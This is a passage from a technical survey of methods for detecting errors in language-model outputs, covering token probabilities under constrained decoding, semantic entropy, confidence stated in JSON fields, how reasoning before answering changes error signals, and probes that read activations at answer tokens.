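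In one call, Qwen2.5-7B added an argument, `year=1882`, that the correct answer didn't contain. Its predictions were slightly uncertain at fewer than five tokens, including the first token of that argument. All the extra samples had the same meaning as the original, so semantic entropy couldn't detect the error.

| Score on all the function-calling tasks together | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole call | 0.76 |
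| Least probable token | 0.72 |
| Average over tokens | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples, exact matching | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples, grouped by parsed structure | 0.74 |
| P(true) | 0.68 |

Semantic entropy has to group calls by their parsed structure because exact matching treats two calls as different answers when only the order of their arguments differs. The entailment model used to group sentences did even worse than exact matching.

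Ye and colleagues then dropped the tokens that the syntax dictates and kept those where the model's choice could make the call right or wrong. These were the values, the function and argument names, and the commas and brackets where the model decides whether to add another argument or stop. A detector that read only the values would have missed the decision to add a year.

With this selection, the calibration error for the probability of the whole call fell from 0.147 to 0.091. Its AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, which was not a statistically significant gain. The calibration of the average barely improved, probably because around half the tokens remained and most of those still had probabilities close to 1. Choosing the right tokens is therefore not enough if the detector then averages them. With the best score, withholding the 30% most uncertain calls raised accuracy from 79% to 86% on the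 task that required several calls and a choice of functions.

### Labels that share a first token

A label in a structured field can be several tokens long, and the first token may not identify the label. Suppose a sentiment field accepts "very positive", "positive", "neutral", "negative" and "very negative". For the first token, the model gives "very" a probability of 0.50, "positive" 0.40, and "neutral" and "negative" 0.10 combined. After "very", it gives "positive" 0.56 and "negative" 0.44.

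The full labels then have probabilities of 0.28 for "very positive" and 0.22 for "very negative". Software that reads only the first token's probability reports 0.50 for "very positive", which includes the 0.22 for the opposite label. If the software also picks the most probable token at each step, it returns "very positive" even though "positive" is the most probable label at 0.40.

The remedy is to score every label in full. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) arranges the labels in a tree that branches wherever two labels diverge, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. Cook and Song also tried scoring only the branching points, leaving out tokens that earlier ones had already determined. Skipping them cut model steps by 88 to 96% on the three largest label sets and left AUROC almost unchanged.

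### Eleven models and five sets of labels

Cook and Song (November 2026) also provide the most direct comparison of confidence scores for structured labels. They tested eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 4, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. All the models answered without reasoning first. The five datasets cover fact checks with 3 labels, film reviews with 5, newsgroup posts with 20, banking queries with 77 and requests to a virtual assistant with 151.

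The models wrote the label as plain text, inside a JSON object, or as a letter that stood for it, with and without constraints on the output. For verbalized confidence, they gave either a percentage or one of five phrases, from "Not at all confident" (scored as 20%) to "Completely confident" (100%). The table gives averages over the datasets for the nine Gemma and Qwen models.

| Output | Source of the confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
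|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, plain text | Agreement of ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Free, plain text | P(true) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Free JSON | Percentage before the label | 0.719 | 0.618 | 0.217 |
| Free JSON | Percentage after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Free JSON | Phrase before the label | 0.721 | 0.606 | 0.167 |
| Free JSON | Phrase after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |
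| Constrained, plain text | Probability of the full label | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Constrained JSON | Probability of the full label, branching points only | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| Constrained, plain letter | Probability of the letter | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 |
| Constrained JSON, letter | Probability of the letter | 0.683 | 0.766 | 0.247 |

Token probabilities ranked errors much better than anything the models wrote about their own confidence. P(true) reached 0.741 on freely written labels, so the constraint doesn't explain the difference.

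The written phrases were better calibrated than the token scores, but some of that advantage may come from the numbers that Cook and Song assigned to the phrases. If a model always wrote "Very confident", which counts as 80%, and was right 72% of the time, its calibration error would be 0.08 and its AUROC 0.5. The token scores are still the better choice if a developer can recalibrate them with graded answers.

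Sampling did worst, probably because the temperature of 0.5 made the samples agree too often. If one of two options has a probability of 0.85 at temperature 1, it has a probability of 0.97 at temperature 0.5, and all ten samples match about three times in four.

Replacing labels with letters kept the AUROC but lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average, though the drop varied by model. In constrained plain text, Gemma 4 E2B's accuracy fell from 0.639 to 0.545, while the 31-billion-parameter Gemma lost less than a point. A letter takes only one model step, so for a strong model it may be the format that takes the least compute and still gives a usable error score.

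Predictable tokens can change which answer scores highest. When Cook and Song divided each label's log-probability by its full length in constrained JSON, average accuracy was 0.681. Dividing by the number of branching points instead raised it to 0.715. For Gemma 4 E4B, accuracy rose from 0.508 to 0.713, so averaging over tokens that involved no choice had made the model look far less capable than it was.

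The distortion in the binary-digit example hardly mattered here. In plain text, rescaling at every branch gave an AUROC of 0.763, rescaling once over complete labels gave 0.764, and the calibration error was the same for both.

Qwen 3.5 9B with a mildly length-adjusted label probability ranked errors best, scoring 0.802. Jev, a commercial classifier trained to give calibrated probabilities, was about level at 0.801. The study used a single prompt for each method and dataset. Most of its uncertainty comes from ambiguous texts rather than missing knowledge, so the figures may not carry over to factual questions. Cook and Song saved each tree with the probabilities from before masking, so testing whether the probability mass removed by masking predicts errors would need no new model runs.

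### The order of the fields

A model writes an object from left to right, so each field can depend only on the fields before it.

| Order of the fields | What the answer can draw on | What the stated confidence can assess |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, answer | The question | How hard the question looks |
| Answer, confidence | The question | The answer itself |
| Answer, reasoning, confidence | The question | The answer and a justification written after it |
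| Reasoning, answer, confidence | The question and the reasoning | The reasoning and the answer |

In all eleven models that Cook and Song tested, confidence percentages written after the label had a higher AUROC than those written before it, though for some models the gap was under 0.02. Accuracy hardly changed, so there is little reason to put the confidence first.

The entries for reasoning are inferred from how the model writes and have less evidence behind them. If the answer comes first, the reasoning can't improve it, but its token probabilities show the model's confidence before any reasoning. If the reasoning comes first, the answer may improve, but its probability will often be close to 1. A developer who wants both signals could request a provisional answer, then the reasoning, then a final answer, and compare the two answers, though that design is also untested here.

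### Does structure lower accuracy?

A format that makes errors easier to detect is a poor choice if it causes many more of them. Tam and colleagues made the influential early claim, in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), that format restrictions hurt reasoning. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as a drop in reasoning performance when models reasoned inside a JSON schema instead of freely. It adds that later papers agree that there is a drop but not on its cause. Reddy and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the shift in probabilities that the mask produces, while Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the prompt.

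In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest losses. On GSM8K, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters solved 77 to 85% of the problems when they could answer in any form. With a mask that forced JSON, they produced a correct answer in valid JSON for only 15 to 52%. But the prompt in the masked runs didn't ask for JSON. More than half of Gemma 2 9B's outputs under the mask were exact duplicates, which suggests that generation had broken down. With a prompt tuned for JSON and no mask, the models reached 84 to 87%. The company behind the study developed the tool that tuned the prompts.

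Nguyen and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that masking does no harm if the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. Let $y^*$ be the correct answer in the required format, with probability $P(y^*)$ before masking, and let $Z_t$ be the mass that the mask keeps at step $t$ of that answer. If the format allows $y^*$, its probability under constraint is

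$$P_{\text{constrained}}(y^*)=\frac{P(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}\ \ge\ P(y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ is above 1. The proof is sound, but it depends on counting every answer outside the format as wrong. In the first yes-or-no question, if "yes" is correct, the mask raises the chance of a right answer from 0.03 to 0.75. If "no" is correct, it raises the chance from 0.01 to 0.25, and it also raises the chance of a wrong "yes" from 0.03 to 0.75. Dividing by $Z$ improves accuracy and hides the warning in the same step. For a system that would rather receive "unclear" than a wrong "yes", the theorem measures the wrong thing.

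The experiments combine reasoning with JSON in three ways. The model can reason in a field inside the object, or reason in plain text and then write a short object with the answer. In the third setup, a separate model call converts free-form reasoning into an object, and the mask raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.6 to 3.1 points. The table gives GSM8K accuracies for the two single-call setups, without and with the mask.

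| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1% → 71.8% | 74.7% → 77.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% → 86.7% | 82.9% → 86.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.7% → 90.9% | 89.4% → 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.2% → 91.9% | 90.4% → 93.9% |

The mask helped in every case, but the largest gains came mostly from how the output was parsed. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct object inside a Markdown code fence as a failure, and only 0.2% of Gemma's JSON met the format without the mask. A developer whose parser strips the fence would see a much smaller gain.

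Some of the gain also comes from extra information about the answer. In a task that asks for the last letters of four names, a mask that enforced only the JSON format did not improve Llama 3 8B's accuracy when the model reasoned freely first. Requiring exactly four letters as well raised accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%.

Results on the same task support the original observation by Tam and colleagues. With the mask on, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3.5 9B, which scored 88.9% and 92.8%. Reasoning inside JSON can therefore lower accuracy, particularly in weaker models, even though the mask isn't the cause.

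A mask that contradicts the prompt can also lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but let them output only substitutes such as "Good" or "Critical". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points.

| Work | Comparison | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | Reasoning inside JSON against free reasoning | Lower |
| Galeone and colleagues | A mask without a JSON instruction against answers in any form | Much lower |
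| Geng and colleagues | Constrained against unconstrained output on several tasks | Up to 4% higher |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same prompt and format, with and without a mask | Equal or higher |
| Cook and Song | Classification in the same format, constrained and free | Equal in plain text, slightly lower in JSON |

Cook and Song found only a small loss in JSON, from 0.723 to 0.715. This needn't contradict the proof, because their parser accepted some free outputs that the mask would have blocked. But a small average change can hide many changes to individual answers. On film reviews, the constraint corrected 7.5% of Qwen3 14B's answers and made another 8.9% wrong. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, yet about one answer in six switched between right and wrong, so an AUROC measured without the constraint may not describe the errors made with it.

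### Valid output with wrong values

When output is unconstrained, a parser can catch some errors with little computation. If a model omits a field or writes a price as text, the parser rejects the object and the system can try again. Constrained decoding guarantees that every complete object passes the parser, including those with wrong values. *Decode-Time Grammars* states explicitly that this guarantee doesn't extend to the meaning of the output.

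Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, scored validity and content separately for five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Between 79% and 100% of each model's outputs matched the schema without a mask, and all of them did with one. Content accuracy also improved, for example from 0.771 to 0.986 for Llama 3.2 1B. On a receipt task, two other models wrote prices as text without the mask and as correct numbers with it. With only 14 tasks per model, one task can noticeably change these scores, but the errors that remained are examples of what a parser can't catch.

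One task required two function calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B wrote only the search, with and without the mask, and the schema allowed this because it required only one call. A stricter schema would have forced a second call but couldn't have ensured that it made sense. With the mask, Llama 3.2 1B made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The automatic scorer still gave it full marks because it checked only that the parameters were present.

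Tighter rules about values can also remove evidence of errors. In the last-letters task, one model worked out the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya", which a program could have flagged as too short. With the four-letter rule, the output became "oyaa", which is correct. But a model that had misread a name would also have produced four letters, and a format check would not have caught the error. The probability mass that the mask removed might still have helped, since the mask had to stop the model from ending the answer after three letters.

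## Detecting errors when the model reasons before answering

When a model reasons before answering, the tokens of its answer can look certain. The reasoning usually names or implies the answer before the model writes it, which makes every other continuation unlikely. Constrained decoding also makes some tokens look certain, but it does so by blocking the alternatives.

Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer. Across all the reasoning the model might write, the probability of an answer is

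$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,z)$$

A detector that reads the answer tokens after one chain of reasoning measures only the last factor, $P(a\mid x,z)$, the probability of the answer given the question and that chain. Suppose 70% of the chains a model might write about Australia's capital conclude that it is Sydney, and 30% conclude that it is Canberra. After either conclusion, the model gives the matching name a probability of 0.99, so the answer looks almost certain whichever chain the model wrote. The answer's entropy is 0.61 nats before the reasoning and 0.06 afterwards, so about nine tenths of the uncertainty is about which chain the model will write. Sampling ten complete responses, each with its own reasoning, would reveal this uncertainty, because the answers would split about seven to three.

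Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect implicit answer conditioning. In their example, a model answers 3 inches both with and without reasoning, but the correct answer is 2. The probability of the wrong answer climbs as the reasoning approaches it and ends up higher than without reasoning. The length of the reasoning alone doesn't explain this increase, because confidence was lower on average when the reasoning was longer.

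In tests of four models that answer questions about images, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, scores from the answer's token probabilities were often the best at ranking wrong answers below correct ones when the models answered without reasoning. When the models reasoned first, these scores ranked answers less well, even where accuracy improved. The share of ten sampled answers that matched the majority answer stayed reliable on all four datasets. The token-probability scores deteriorated more in a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason than in the ordinary version prompted to reason.

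Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, compared the same two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. Among the "yes" answers, the entropy of the answer tokens detected errors with an AUROC of 0.899 in the version that answers directly and 0.492 in the version that reasons first. The two versions were trained differently, which may explain part of the gap, and the AUROCs are based on only 51 and 34 errors. Answer entropy remained informative in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, another model that reasons first, with an AUROC of 0.716.

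### What happens to multiple-choice answers

The broadest study of reasoning and error detection in text models is *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025). In its pilot experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions either directly or after writing up to 512 tokens of reasoning, and the researchers then measured the probabilities of the option letters. The table shows the results with the plain instruction to think step by step, for an ordinary Llama model and for a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason.

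| Model | Test | Accuracy, direct → reasoning | AUROC, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 90.50% → 97.67% | 0.860 → 0.774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 90.16% → 94.96% | 0.798 → 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 80.79% → 91.57% | 0.800 → 0.761 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ARC-Challenge | 67.41% → 87.94% | 0.782 → 0.702 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | CommonsenseQA | 59.26% → 72.38% | 0.731 → 0.683 |
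| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MMLU | 54.62% → 77.36% | 0.718 → 0.642 |

Two other reasoning prompts also lowered AUROC on every test, so AUROC fell in all 18 comparisons for these two models. On ARC-Challenge, entropy over the options fell by 72% for Llama and by 93% for the DeepSeek model. With reasoning, the DeepSeek model had lower entropy than Llama on all three tests, although it made more errors.

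The drop on ARC-Challenge is the least certain of the Llama results. Of the test's 1,172 questions, Llama got about 111 wrong when it answered directly and only 27 with reasoning. By the usual approximation, an AUROC based on 27 errors is uncertain by about ±0.10, which is more than the drop. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, about 1,180 errors remained, so the smaller drop of 0.04 there is better evidence.

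Reasoning also corrected many answers, so the two AUROCs describe different sets of errors. This matters less in one comparison, where the prompt asked Llama to break each CommonsenseQA question into smaller problems. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 89.9%, yet AUROC fell to 0.762. The model may have got different questions wrong, but having fewer errors can't explain the drop.

Reasoning can still be the better choice despite its lower AUROC. If a system must keep its error rate below 5% on ARC-Challenge, Llama can return every answer without a detector when it reasons first, but has to withhold some answers when it doesn't.

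### Checking the count of 440 in 768

The main study used free answers and summaries. Cheng and colleagues combined four models, three reasoning prompts, four datasets, two grading rules and eight detectors, giving 768 comparisons with direct answering. They report that AUROC fell in 440 (57%).

The paper's detailed results omit stated confidence for the DeepSeek model and for the summaries, which leaves 726 comparisons. AUROC falls in 451 of these, or 62%. The share is 68% when the grading software matched the wording of a reference answer and 56% when it compared meanings. The summary table, which omits stated confidence altogether, shows a similar gap, 66% against 53%. Since the comparisons share models, questions and answers, 56% is weak evidence of a general decline.

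The number of falls also doesn't show how large they are. The last two columns of the table below give the average change in AUROC on the three question-answering datasets with the plain step-by-step prompt.

| Detector | AUROC fell in | Change, wording graded | Change, meaning graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 42 of 54 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Asking the model whether other samples support the answer | 69 of 96 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
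| Token probability adjusted for how focused the activations are | 69 of 96 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Perplexity | 68 of 96 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Contradictions between samples | 58 of 96 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Hidden-state score | 53 of 96 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Spread of the samples' internal representations | 50 of 96 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Attention score | 42 of 96 | +0.05 | −0.02 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning does the most harm to self-evaluation and methods based on internal states, and the least to methods based on consistency. Their results support the claim about self-evaluation, but the claim about internal states depends on counting perplexity and the adjusted token probability as internal-state methods. The two scores computed directly from hidden states and attention fell less often than the search for contradictions between samples, which is a consistency method, and the attention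 score fell least of all.

However, that score varies greatly by task. When wording was graded, it fell in 6 of 36 comparisons on questions and in all 12 on summaries. Both scores came from a single layer that earlier studies had found to work best, but other layers might suit reasoning better.

Both grading rules are affected by the answer format. Matching on wording penalises long answers, and reasoning makes answers longer. Grading by meaning gave very different results for different reasoning prompts, which suggests that the style of the answers partly affected the grades. On the HaluEval questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by meaning rose from 40% to 77% with the step-by-step prompt and to 78% with another reasoning prompt, but was 39% with the prompt to break the question down. By wording, the step-by-step prompt raised accuracy only from 30% to 37%. In a check of 150 answers, the correlation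 between automatic and human grades was 0.66 to 0.69 for all the measures.

The pilot is smaller than the main study but provides stronger evidence, because its answers are letters, which software can grade without judging wording. The pilot supports a narrower conclusion, that the probability of the final answer is a weaker signal of error when the model reasons first.

One wrong answer from the main study shows that detectors can give conflicting results. Asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model that reasoned before answering cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" and gave the wrong title. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0, but repeated sampling still produced the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, in 3 of 15 samples with one method and 1 of 20 with another.

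### Entropy across the reasoning

If the uncertainty lies in the choice of reasoning, some of it should appear in the reasoning tokens. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026, *REWIND*) tested this by drawing 20 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH500 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They computed the entropy at every token of each full response.

Wrong answers had higher mean entropy than right answers on 88% of the 463 problems that had both. Across all 463, the mean entropy of the wrong answers was 112% higher on average, with a median of 84%. Each comparison is within a single problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the result.

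| Score over the full response | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.746 |
| Largest rise from one token to the next | 0.724 |
| Highest entropy of any token | 0.677 |

The average beats the maximum, which fits the finding by Seifi and colleagues that the most uncertain token is nearly useless on long answers.

Ding and colleagues also found that wrong answers had higher entropy on problems the model usually solved than on problems it usually failed. Entropy is therefore lowest for the errors the model makes most often, which sampling is also most likely to miss.

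In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) compared entropy over the full response with entropy over the answer alone. They tested three image models that had been trained to reason, using 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. Wrong answers had higher full-response entropy in all nine pairings of model and benchmark, and every difference was statistically significant. Answer entropy was unstable. In most pairings, it either differed only weakly between right and wrong answers or was lower for wrong ones.

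Their results also show that text entropy can't detect when a model's reasoning no longer depends on the image. As the models reasoned, their attention to the part of the image that contained the evidence fell, with average losses of 53% to 91% across the pairings, but the text they wrote could still be fluent and low in entropy. Flagging confident answers with low attention to the image reduced the error rate by up to 1.9 percentage points when the system answered 90% of the questions. The flag helped only on tasks that required the model to keep using the image, and not on symbolic tasks, where a model can safely stop using it after reading the problem.

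Singal measured mean entropy over the reasoning and over the answer for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The table covers all usable answers, not only "yes" answers.

| Questions | Answer entropy | Reasoning entropy | Length of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object in the picture? | 0.554 | 0.636 | 0.686 |
| Illusions, charts and edited images | 0.602 | 0.768 | 0.630 |
| General questions about images | 0.595 | 0.680 | not given |

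Reasoning entropy detected errors better than answer entropy on all three sets. On the object questions, reasoning length alone did better still, and a developer can measure it by counting tokens, without access to probabilities. Length thresholds transferred poorly between tasks, though, because harder questions lead to longer reasoning.

These signals don't fully replace answer entropy. The reasoning model reached 93.8% accuracy on the 62.7% of object questions that remained after withholding unclear answers and those with the most suspicious reasoning. The version that answered directly used answer entropy to decide which answers to withhold, and reached 96.7% accuracy on the remaining 63.0%. On questions this easy, leaving out the reasoning saves computation and makes errors easier to screen out.

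#### Measuring the answer at every step

Averages over tokens mix doubt about the answer with doubt about the wording. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, instead measures uncertainty about the answer itself as the reasoning proceeds:

1. Have the model write one solution and split it into steps.
2. Cut the solution off after each step and sample five completions from that point.
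3. Compute the entropy $H_k$ of the five final answers after step $k$.
4. Flag the solution if $H_{k+1}>H_k+0.01$ at any step, which means that the model became less sure of the answer.

The table below gives the accuracy of solutions whose entropy never rose and of those the rule flagged. The last column gives the flag's AUROC, calculated from these accuracies and the share of solutions in each group.

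| Test | Never rose | Flagged | AUROC of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 300 problems, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8% | 46.8% | 0.59 |
| GSM8K, all 1,319 problems | 93.2% | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| MATH-500 | 63.7% | 30.4% | 0.64 |

The gaps in accuracy are large, but the AUROCs are modest, partly because a yes-or-no flag can't rank solutions within each group. The full GSM8K run implies an overall accuracy of about 90%, compared with 63% in the pilot, so something other than the number of problems must have changed. The larger runs deserve more weight.

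In the pilot, the total drop in entropy from the first step to the last had no significant relation to correctness. A model that quickly settles on a wrong answer also shows a large drop. Of the 221 solutions whose entropy never rose, 68.8% were correct. Accuracy was 65.2% for the same number of solutions with the lowest entropy at the last step, and 63.3% for those the model rated most likely to be correct, which is almost the same as accepting every solution.

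The method uses about 1,500 tokens per question, an eighth as many as a vote among 40 complete solutions. But a vote among three or five solutions can do slightly better when the system answers the same share of questions. Zhao therefore recommends the flag as a first check that uses few tokens. The method requires answers that software can match easily, such as numbers.

#### Comparing two models along the same reasoning

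A second model can also score the first one's reasoning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, run two models over the same text and count the tokens at which their predictions differ strongly. Confidence is 0.95 with no such tokens and falls linearly to 0.05 at ten or more. Across eight models and four sets of competition mathematics problems, the average calibration error was 13.0%, compared with 32.7% to 42.4% for scores from token probabilities or entropy over the full sequence.

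When the first model doesn't reveal its probabilities, two outside models from one family can do the counting, so the method can be used with commercial systems. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from 32–40% to 14–16%. These results concern calibration, not ranking. A developer would need a small validation set to set the threshold for a strong difference in each model family.

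### Detectors that read only the announced answer

Some detectors meant to judge whether the reasoning is sound may instead rely on the final answer. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. Both tests edit the model's output but keep the original label, so a response that was wrong still counts as wrong after the edit.

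- **Force** replaces the final answer in every sample with the correct one, written in a standard form. The reasoning stays the same.
- **Remove** deletes the steps that announce the answer and leaves the rest.

A detector that evaluates the reasoning should still work after either edit. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested eight detectors on ten samples per question, using five models and four benchmarks of logical, scientific, mathematical and causal reasoning. The averages below cover all 20 pairings of model and benchmark.

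| Detector | What it compares | AUROC, Force | AUROC, Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Final answers | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of final answers | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Embedding similarity | Numerical summaries of the samples' text | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RACE | Reasoning, answers and the fit between them | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| TRACT | Wording of the reasoning | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Exact matching and semantic entropy necessarily score 0.50 under Force because they compare answers, and Force makes all the answers identical. Disagreement between final answers is legitimate evidence of error, so relying on it is not a fault in a detector meant to catch wrong answers.

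The result for RACE is more serious, because RACE is supposed to assess the reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, its AUROC with Gemma-3-27B was 0.24 under Force and 0.59 under Remove, even though the reasoning was the same. An AUROC of 0.24 means RACE usually scored responses with sound answers as more suspicious than the others.

TRACT, Zollicoffer and colleagues' own method, uses simple features of the text. Its error score rises when hedging increases from step to step, when one sample is much longer than the rest, or when the samples use different words in the middle and at the end. It is designed to ignore the announcement of the answer, which largely explains its stability under both tests. The design doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, so the result of 0.67 shows that the wording of the reasoning carries some information about errors. Results varied widely, from 0.45 with Nova Pro to 0.84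 with Nemotron-30B on the same logic benchmark.

The Force test also resembles a practical problem, the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, where only the reasoning can differ between samples. But the match is imperfect because many of the test's chains originally reached different answers. When a model makes a truly consistent error, its chains may also be similar. Nobody appears to have tested TRACT only on truly consistent errors.

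For ordinary use, the two sources of evidence work better together. On unedited responses, combining TRACT with the best other detector for each model raised its average AUROC from 0.59–0.78 across the five models to 0.75–0.88. Exact matching and semantic entropy were the most consistently helpful additions. Choosing the best detector after seeing the results probably inflates the gains slightly.

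Passing both tests doesn't prove that a detector checks the logic. TRACT can't distinguish valid steps from invalid ones, so a fluent, orderly derivation with a false premise would probably get a low error score.

### When reasoning improves stated confidence

The strongest evidence that reasoning can make errors easier to detect comes from models stating their confidence in words. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six models trained to reason with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model worked through the question, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

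Two of the six datasets contain factual questions on which reasoning hardly improves accuracy, so better answers can't explain the gains on those two datasets. These are the results for three of the pairs.

| Ordinary → reasoning model | Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
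| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | NonambigQA | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 0.814 → 0.824 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 0.640 → 0.570 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | TriviaQA | 0.715 → 0.687 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | NonambigQA | 0.511 → 0.452 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

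Both measures improved in every row, even where accuracy fell. The gains in AUROC were small except for GLM. The ordinary Qwen model gave more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers one of the two highest levels, while the reasoning version used a wider range of levels.

On multiple-choice questions, AUROC sometimes fell, for example from 0.681 to 0.633 for GLM on one set of mathematics questions. Yoon and colleagues attributed this to the answer format. The ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was not and they chose the closest one. The options thus gave them a clue about their own errors that a free-answer format would not.

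These results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, who found that AUROC fell more often for stated confidence than for any other detector. But the two studies tested different kinds of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues report stated confidence only for ordinary models given a short prompt to reason, and such models often write one continuous justification without revisiting earlier steps. Yoon and colleagues tested models trained to try alternatives, check their work and go back. These models' calibration improved steadily as they reasoned, and it got worse when Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives and corrections from the text. Ordinary models also became better calibrated after seeing examples of this kind of reasoning. The most likely explanation is that reasoning improves stated confidence when it includes a real search for mistakes, though no study has tested both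 kinds of reasoning with the same set of detectors.

Longer reasoning isn't enough by itself to make errors detectable. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) used prompts to vary the amount of reasoning, starting from direct answers and a chain of two or three sentences, and found that more reasoning inflated stated confidence. Difficulty also matters. Li, Liu and colleagues found that stated confidence had an average calibration error of 35% on competition mathematics.

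A confidence figure written before the answer estimates something different from one written after it, as is also true in a JSON object. *CALIBER* (2026) argues that the two therefore need different training targets. If a model solves a problem in 7 of 10 attempts, the target for a figure written before the reasoning is 0.7 on every attempt. For a figure written after the answer, the target is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

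*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training models to state calibrated confidence after reasoning reduced overconfident errors without reducing reasoning accuracy. The paper attributes this to a weak confidence signal already present in the activations during reasoning, which training made the model express more faithfully in its output.

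## Training and placing probes for the format in use

A probe can read that confidence signal from the activations without retraining the model. A developer has to choose which token and layer the probe reads and what kind of answers to train it on. A probe that works well in one format can fail in another, even on the same questions.

### Finding the token that carries the answer

When the answer is a single letter, there is little choice about which token to probe. In a sentence such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", a probe could read any of a dozen tokens, and earlier studies typically used the last one or averaged over all of them. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found a better position at the exact answer tokens, here "Hartford". These are the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, whatever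 text follows.

The models answered freely, and a linear probe was trained at each position. The table shows AUROCs for two instruction-tuned models on trivia and mathematics questions.

| Token the probe reads | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, trivia | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
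| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The signal is strong just after the question, fades while the model writes its opening words, peaks at the answer, then drops and partly recovers at the end. The gain from moving the probe ranges from 0.02 for Llama on trivia to 0.18 for Mistral on mathematics. Using only the answer's token probabilities often helps too. On trivia with Mistral, the score from the least probable token rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

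The answer token is harder to find in a sentence because its position changes from answer to answer. Orgad and colleagues used a second prompt, with worked examples, to have a language model extract the answer. In a deployed system, this adds a model call for each response and another source of mistakes. Missing by one token may do little harm, since the token after the answer worked about as well. Extracting the wrong answer, such as a city that the model mentioned and then rejected, would be worse. A parser can find the value in a JSON object without a second model, so structured output may be easier to probe than a sentence, although this is an untested inference from the format.

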